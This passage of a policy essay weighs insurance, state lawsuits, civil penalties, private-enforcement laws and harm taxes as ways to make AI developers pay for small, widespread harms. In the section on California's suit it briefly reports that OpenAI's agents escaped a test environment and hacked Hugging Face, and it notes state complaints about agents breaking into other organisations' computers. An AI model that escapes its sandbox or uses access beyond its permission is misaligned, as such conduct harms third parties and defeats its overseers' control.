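He also wrote in July that the bill had failed, but legislators rewrote it and passed it in August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the governor approved it on September 9. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the presumption. The new law requires a state agency to set up a system for selecting and regulating auditors by January 1, 2028. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The law gives developers no protection from lawsuits and does not require them to carry insurance, so it does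 little to raise or lower their liability for small harms.

Connecticut's new AI law is closer to what Weil opposes. It sets up a pilot scheme with up to five auditors, whose certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and similar incidents, has already given insurers a chance to improve one kind of software safety. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this coverage. Officials hoped insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for using them, as fire insurers reward customers who install sprinklers.

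The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Most insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical tests. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if it had set it up badly. Insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security hardly lowered the price. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

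A second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), adds that insurers struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied to investigate incidents sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might obtain the records. Insurers that wanted more thorough inspections also risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

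If AI insurance follows the same course, the assistant's developer will pay a premium based on its revenue. The premium will be the same with or without the flaw, so it will give the developer no reason to fix the flaw.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may price some AI risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent. They are less hopeful about chatbots that give customers wrong advice or prices. Even an error affecting millions of people may give insurers little data, because people who lose $4 do not file claims. The insurer sees at most one class action, possibly years after the error.

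Weil's plan is more promising for the largest developers than the history of cyber insurance suggests. Most cyber insurers had thousands of customers, each paying too little to justify a detailed inspection. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and an insurer that collects $50 million from one of them can afford to spend $1 million on testing. Weil would also make insurance compulsory and require developers to bear part of each loss. These differences don't help much with the many small companies that build products on those developers' models.

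Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic that companies will be able to buy AI cover. They note that many existing policies cover AI without mentioning it, and they expect specialist policies to grow like cyber insurance, which became a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but Schwarcz and Wolff complain that the cyber market reached that size without making its customers much safer.

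### Insurers' retreat from AI

For now, many insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. More than 60 insurers applied to state regulators for AI exclusions this year, and by April regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

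Insurers do not have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, has permission to use one but told regulators it had no plans to do so. Insurance is also still available for some small, widespread harms. According to CSIS, employers can still insure against claims that an AI hiring tool discriminated, and specialist cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI.

Insurers are withdrawing partly because they cannot see how their customers use AI, and partly because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurance normally works by spreading unrelated losses across many customers. If 1,000 shops use the same chatbot and it gives all their customers wrong prices, their insurer faces 1,000 claims at the same time.

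Specialist insurers are starting to provide the missing cover. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which would pay for the harm in the running example but not for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A law that required much more cover than insurers would sell could amount to a ban.

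Developers could get around compulsory insurance by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive would satisfy a badly drafted insurance law without putting any outsider's money at risk, so no independent party would have a reason to inspect the developer.

Insurance may work better for diffuse harm if payment depends on measured performance, so that nobody has to sue. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These policies protect the business that buys them, but Amir and colleagues propose something similar for users of AI legal services, with constant monitoring and compensation on set terms instead of through litigation.

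If the assistant's insurer had to send $4 to every user the flaw affected, it would expect to pay up to $200 million instead of $50 million, and class waivers would make no difference. The developer would have a strong reason to fix the flaw. But the insurer would need access to the developer's records to find the losses, and a legislature would have to decide which errors deserve payment. Such a system would be closer to a compulsory refund scheme than to liability insurance.

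### Paying twice for the same injury

Wider liability also makes insurance more expensive, and companies pass the cost on to customers. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, because many of them already have health insurance or other cover for the same injuries.

Suppose a home robot causes injuries that cost an average of $5 per user to treat, which health insurance already pays. Strict liability makes the manufacturer more careful, and the average cost falls to $4. If every dollar of damages costs another dollar in legal and administrative expenses, the robot's price rises by $8. Users get an average of $4 back as damages, for bills their health insurers have already paid, and save $1 on health premiums. The average user is $3 worse off, even though the robot is safer.

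The argument has much less force when the loss is $4, because nobody buys insurance against losing $4. But compulsory cover would still cost the developer an extra $15 million, or 30 cents per user, if the insurer added 30 percent to a pure premium of $50 million for its own expenses and profit. If the developer could have paid the judgment itself, that money would add little deterrence unless the insurer found problems the developer would have missed.

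### Cars and nuclear reactors

Supporters of compulsory insurance often cite car insurance. Massachusetts required drivers to carry insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Motor insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many introduced compulsory insurance. It found that road deaths rose as more drivers were insured, and concluded that insured drivers took less care. This fits Shavell's prediction for insurers that can't observe care, since a motor insurer of that period could see a driver's past accidents but not how they drove. An AI developer keeps detailed records of what its product does, so its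 insurer could in principle see much more.

The nuclear scheme is closer to what Weil wants for catastrophes. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers refused to cover reactors fully at a price power companies could afford. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so operators have little financial reason to consider harm beyond it.

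Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, but it is hard to tell how much safer this has made the plants. The Act covers every commercial reactor in the country, so there is no uninsured group for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects all of the reactors, and any improvement in safety may be partly due to those inspections.

CSIS doubts that the scheme would transfer easily to AI. There are only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and a reactor accident is a single, obvious local event. A faulty AI model can cause losses in thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. When each loss is only $4, it may take years for anyone to discover the accident.

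## Government suits, civil penalties and taxes

Compulsory insurance does little for the assistant's users if nobody is likely to sue. A government can sue even if none of them does. Every US state prohibits deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can enforce the ban in state court.

*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying state law lets her act "on behalf of the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt". The state is the plaintiff, so no judge has to certify a class. Users' arbitration clauses do not bind the state, because it never agreed to them. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a federal agency in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), where a cook had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer but the agency had not. For the same reason, a California appeals court in 2023 let the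 state sue Uber and Lyft despite their drivers' arbitration agreements.

Federal standing rules do not apply in state courts. A state also does not usually have to prove that any particular customer believed a misleading statement, so a court may not need to read millions of chatbot transcripts.

An attorney general can demand documents before suing, whereas a private lawyer normally has to file a case first, but companies do not always cooperate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

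### A penalty equal to the harm

Suppose a single national enforcer could fine the assistant's developer $200 million, the total harm, and had a 25 percent chance of discovering the flaw and winning. The expected fine would be $50 million, so the developer would spend $30 million on prevention. A viable class action would create the same expected liability, but class waivers would eliminate that liability without affecting the fine. The enforcer doesn't need to earn a fee, so it could also pursue a flaw that affected too few people to attract a class-action lawyer.

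State attorneys general sue only for their own residents, which weakens the threat. The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 have about 7 percent of the country's population. If they had 7 percent of the assistant's users and were certain to win penalties equal to the harm, the developer would pay $14 million and would still save money by leaving the flaw in place. If the chance of success were 25 percent, states with more than 60 percent of the users would have to be willing to sue to make fixing the flaw worthwhile for the developer.

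A few states can make up the difference by asking for more than their residents lost, and per-violation penalties make this easy. If 500,000 of the assistant's users live in Iowa, they have lost $2 million in total. Iowa is seeking up to $40,000 per violation from OpenAI, and at that rate the assistant's developer could owe $20 billion for one violation per user. A penalty of $4 per violation would match the harm, and $16 would correct for a *q* of 0.25. The judge has to choose a penalty between nothing and thousands of times the loss.

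The total penalty also depends on what counts as a violation. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each deceptive communication. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total penalty in 2022. If a court counted an AI developer's misleading messages the same way, the total could be very large even if the penalty for each message were small.

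A federal agency could cover all 50 million users in one case, but the Federal Trade Commission has weaker powers than many states. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and in AMG Capital v. FTC (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds in federal court. It can still investigate, and according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, on the day the eight states sued.

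### What Texas collected

Texas has a law similar to BIPA but leaves its enforcement to the attorney general. In February 2022 the state sued Meta over the same photo-tagging feature as in the Illinois case, according to George and Newman (2024), of the law firm Haynes Boone. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, which it will pay over five years. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the attorney general's office did not say whether the money would go into the state's general fund.

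ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit* compares the Texas settlement with the $650 million settlement for Illinois users. The Texas payment is more than twice as large, but it comes to $45 for each of the state's about 31 million residents, compared with about $50 for each of Illinois's 13 million.

The two settlement amounts are surprisingly close, given how different the laws are. Texas allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, five times BIPA's top figure. If Meta had scanned half of all Texans once each, the maximum penalty would have been almost $390 billion. Both settlements were far below what the statutes allowed, so raising the penalty from $5,000 to $25,000 may not change what a very large company expects to pay.

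In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, or about $44 per resident, over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing. In Illinois it had paid $100 million in 2022, or less than $8 per resident, over face grouping in Google Photos. It isn't clear how much of the $44 in Texas was for biometric data.

The state's delay makes Texas a weaker example of deterrence, despite the sums involved. Texas had its biometric law by 2009, but the Texas Attorney General described the Meta case as the first under it. Illinois users had brought a private suit against Facebook in 2015, about seven years before Texas sued. By the time Texas did, the company had already announced the end of its face recognition system.

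### The state suits against OpenAI

The eight suits of October 14 came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while cutting short its safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix report that most of the states' examples involve physical harm, such as encouraging violence and suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to AI agents that break into other organisations' computers.

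Some of the claims concern losses like those of the assistant's users. The complaints mention poor tax advice, and in one of its five counts Arizona alleges that OpenAI unfairly offers unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. If bad tax advice cost a million people $4 each, a private class action might fail because each person had a different conversation. Arizona can instead argue that offering the service in this form was an unfair practice, but it would still have to show that the practice was likely to cause substantial harm.

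The states suing OpenAI seek different remedies, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Nebraska wants $50,000 per violation of its law on online services for minors, and Idaho wants $5,000 per violation. Iowa also wants refunds for consumers, the deletion of Iowans' data, and a halt to new tests of advanced models until outsiders have checked the safeguards.

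Florida sued OpenAI in June, seeking damages, the company's profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes another consumer-protection suit, which also names OpenAI's chief executive.

California's suit, filed on November 16, focuses instead on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

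A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air or a clear road. A nuisance claim could therefore suit harms that have no individual victim in law, such as damage to the information environment. But courts sometimes reject new uses of such claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want courts to manage public policy in this way. None of the state suits against OpenAI has yet produced a judgment, so we don't know whether courts will grant what the states ask for.

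### An injunction without damages

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups brought a case under the same state law, the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as the defendants. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the suit aims to stop the development of AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

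The groups want an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), not damages, which the law doesn't offer private plaintiffs. The state, however, can collect up to $2,500 per violation.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing large numbers of garages and restaurants over minor violations and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

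The loss can be tiny. California's Supreme Court held in Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011) that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even if the locks worked. A user who lost $4 because of the developer's unfair practice would pass this test.

Unlike the lock buyers, the nonprofits are not suing over a purchase, but a later ruling helps them. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the same court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to fight a practice that threatens its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. Each group will therefore need to show that the companies' conduct caused it to spend resources on a response, for reasons other than this case.

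An injunction would do little to deter the assistant's developer. If a court can only order it to fix the flaw, the developer will wait for the order. With a 25 percent chance of an order, waiting has an expected cost of $7.5 million, compared with $30 million for fixing the flaw now. An order to stop developing new models would be a much greater deterrent because it would cost the developer far more, but a judge is unlikely to impose one over a billing error.

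### Who gets sued, and for how much

An attorney general's office has limited staff and many other duties, but states can hire private firms to help. Top Class Actions (2026) lists lawyers from Keller Postman alongside Florida's own in the state's case against OpenAI. The eight October suits share counsel and long identical passages, which saves work but means a weak argument may fail in several states.

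Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and most are elected. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but it means that a developer's chance of being sued may depend on its popularity and on which party runs a state, as well as on how much harm it does.

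Voters are more likely to notice a child's death than a $4 overcharge. Governments sometimes act on small losses, as the Australian regulator did in its case against Microsoft, but those losses were easy to see on bank statements. A developer can reasonably expect a less visible harm to go unpunished for longer.

Government settlements can also be low. Forty states settled with Google in 2022 for about $390 million over location tracking, probably less than $2 per resident. Texas later got more than 20 times that per resident for a broader set of claims. Newsroom America puts the states' winnings from their approach to Meta at $942 million, about two days of the company's revenue. An attorney general who wants a victory before the next election may accept a settlement smaller than the harm, much as a class-action lawyer may settle early for a good fee.

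Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that civil penalties go to the state and that users have no fund to apply to. Who receives the money matters little for deterrence, but people who have lost more than $4 may still need their own suit.

### Private suits on the state's behalf

Private suits can fill some of these gaps. If a class action and a government suit each have an independent 25 percent chance of making the assistant's developer pay, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44 percent. The developer's expected payment is $87.5 million if it can be made to pay only once for the same harm, and $100 million if both suits can recover for it. Paying twice is not necessarily excessive when most wrongdoers escape both suits, but courts would have to consider the total.

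A legislature can also let private people collect the state's penalties for a share of the money. The oldest American example is the qui tam suit, in which someone sues in the government's name. Under the federal False Claims Act, whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government usually receive between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that these whistleblowers have standing because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim.

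California's Private Attorneys General Act extends this idea to ordinary people's small losses. A worker can sue without class certification over labour law violations that also affected colleagues. Since a 2024 reform, the workers keep 35 percent of the penalties. Employers can send the worker's own claim to arbitration, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the worker can still pursue the colleagues' claims in court.

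Suppose a similar law for consumers set the assistant's penalty at $200 million and gave 25 percent of it to whoever brought the case. With a 25 percent chance of winning, that party would expect $12.5 million on average, enough to justify a suit that cost $5 million. The figures are the same as for the class action, but a class waiver would no longer stop the suit.

Such laws can attract trivial cases, as California's experience before Proposition 64 shows. The 2024 reform lowered that risk by capping penalties at 15 percent of the usual amount for employers that had already taken reasonable steps to comply. A law could also let the attorney general dismiss weak suits, which would partly answer Justice Kavanaugh's objection that private lawyers are not accountable to the public. Federal courts may still refuse these suits, so state court is safer. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that a Walmart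 worker could not seek labour penalties in federal court for violations that had not affected him.

### Taxing the harm

A tax requires no lawsuit. Weil considers it the best response to climate change, because a power plant's emissions are easy to measure but nobody can trace a particular flood to them. The government would charge the plant for the estimated damage from each additional ton of carbon dioxide, which the Environmental Protection Agency put at about $190 in 2023. A plant that had to pay this would cut every ton it could avoid for less than that.

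Weil expects the opposite with AI. A tax would be difficult to set because it is hard to say how much a given decision by a developer adds to the risk, but the resulting harm should be easier to trace.

His argument involves two questions, whether the harmful output can be measured and whether the damage can be traced. Diffuse AI harms do not fall neatly on either side:

| Harm | Can a victim trace it? | What could a government measure? |
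|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | Yes, from a bank statement | Dollars overcharged |
| Voiceprint made without consent | Yes, if the person finds out | Number of voiceprints, but with no agreed price |
| Biased refund filter | Only for the group as a whole | Extra refusals, by testing the filter |
| Worse public information | No | Amount of AI-written text, but not the harm per word |

The biased filter is the best candidate for something like a carbon tax, because a test can estimate the number of victims even though nobody can identify the actual people. Worse public information is like climate change only in that the harm can't be traced. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but a thousand words from a chatbot may mislead a reader or help a student.

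Taxing the use of AI would be simple but badly aimed. If the assistant had 10 billion conversations a year, a tax of 2 cents on each would raise $200 million. The developer would pay the same with or without the flaw, so it would have no new reason to spend $30 million removing it.

A charge based on audits would work better. Suppose a regulator examined 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and found an average loss of $4. If losses had a standard deviation of $10, the estimate would be accurate to within about 20 cents, and the total harm would be between $190 million and $210 million. The government could then charge the developer $200 million without any user making a claim. If such audits were routine, *q* would be close to 1 for any harm that the auditors knew how to look for. They could still miss unfamiliar harms, and they would need to put a dollar value on harms such as a stolen voiceprint.

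The nearest academic proposal comes from *Data Pollution* (2019), in which the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar compares the social harm from collecting personal data to industrial pollution. He argues that private lawsuits cannot control this harm and considers a tax on data as one alternative. A New York bill introduced in 2021, which did not become law, would have taxed large data collectors each month, starting at 5 cents per consumer. Because the tax did not depend on how well a company protected the data, it would have given companies a reason to collect data on fewer people but not to protect the data better.

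The better-known proposals for taxing AI are mainly about lost jobs. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax," in which the government would collect perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models and redistribute it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would owe about $500 million a quarter under Amodei's tax, whether or not its products had overcharged anyone.
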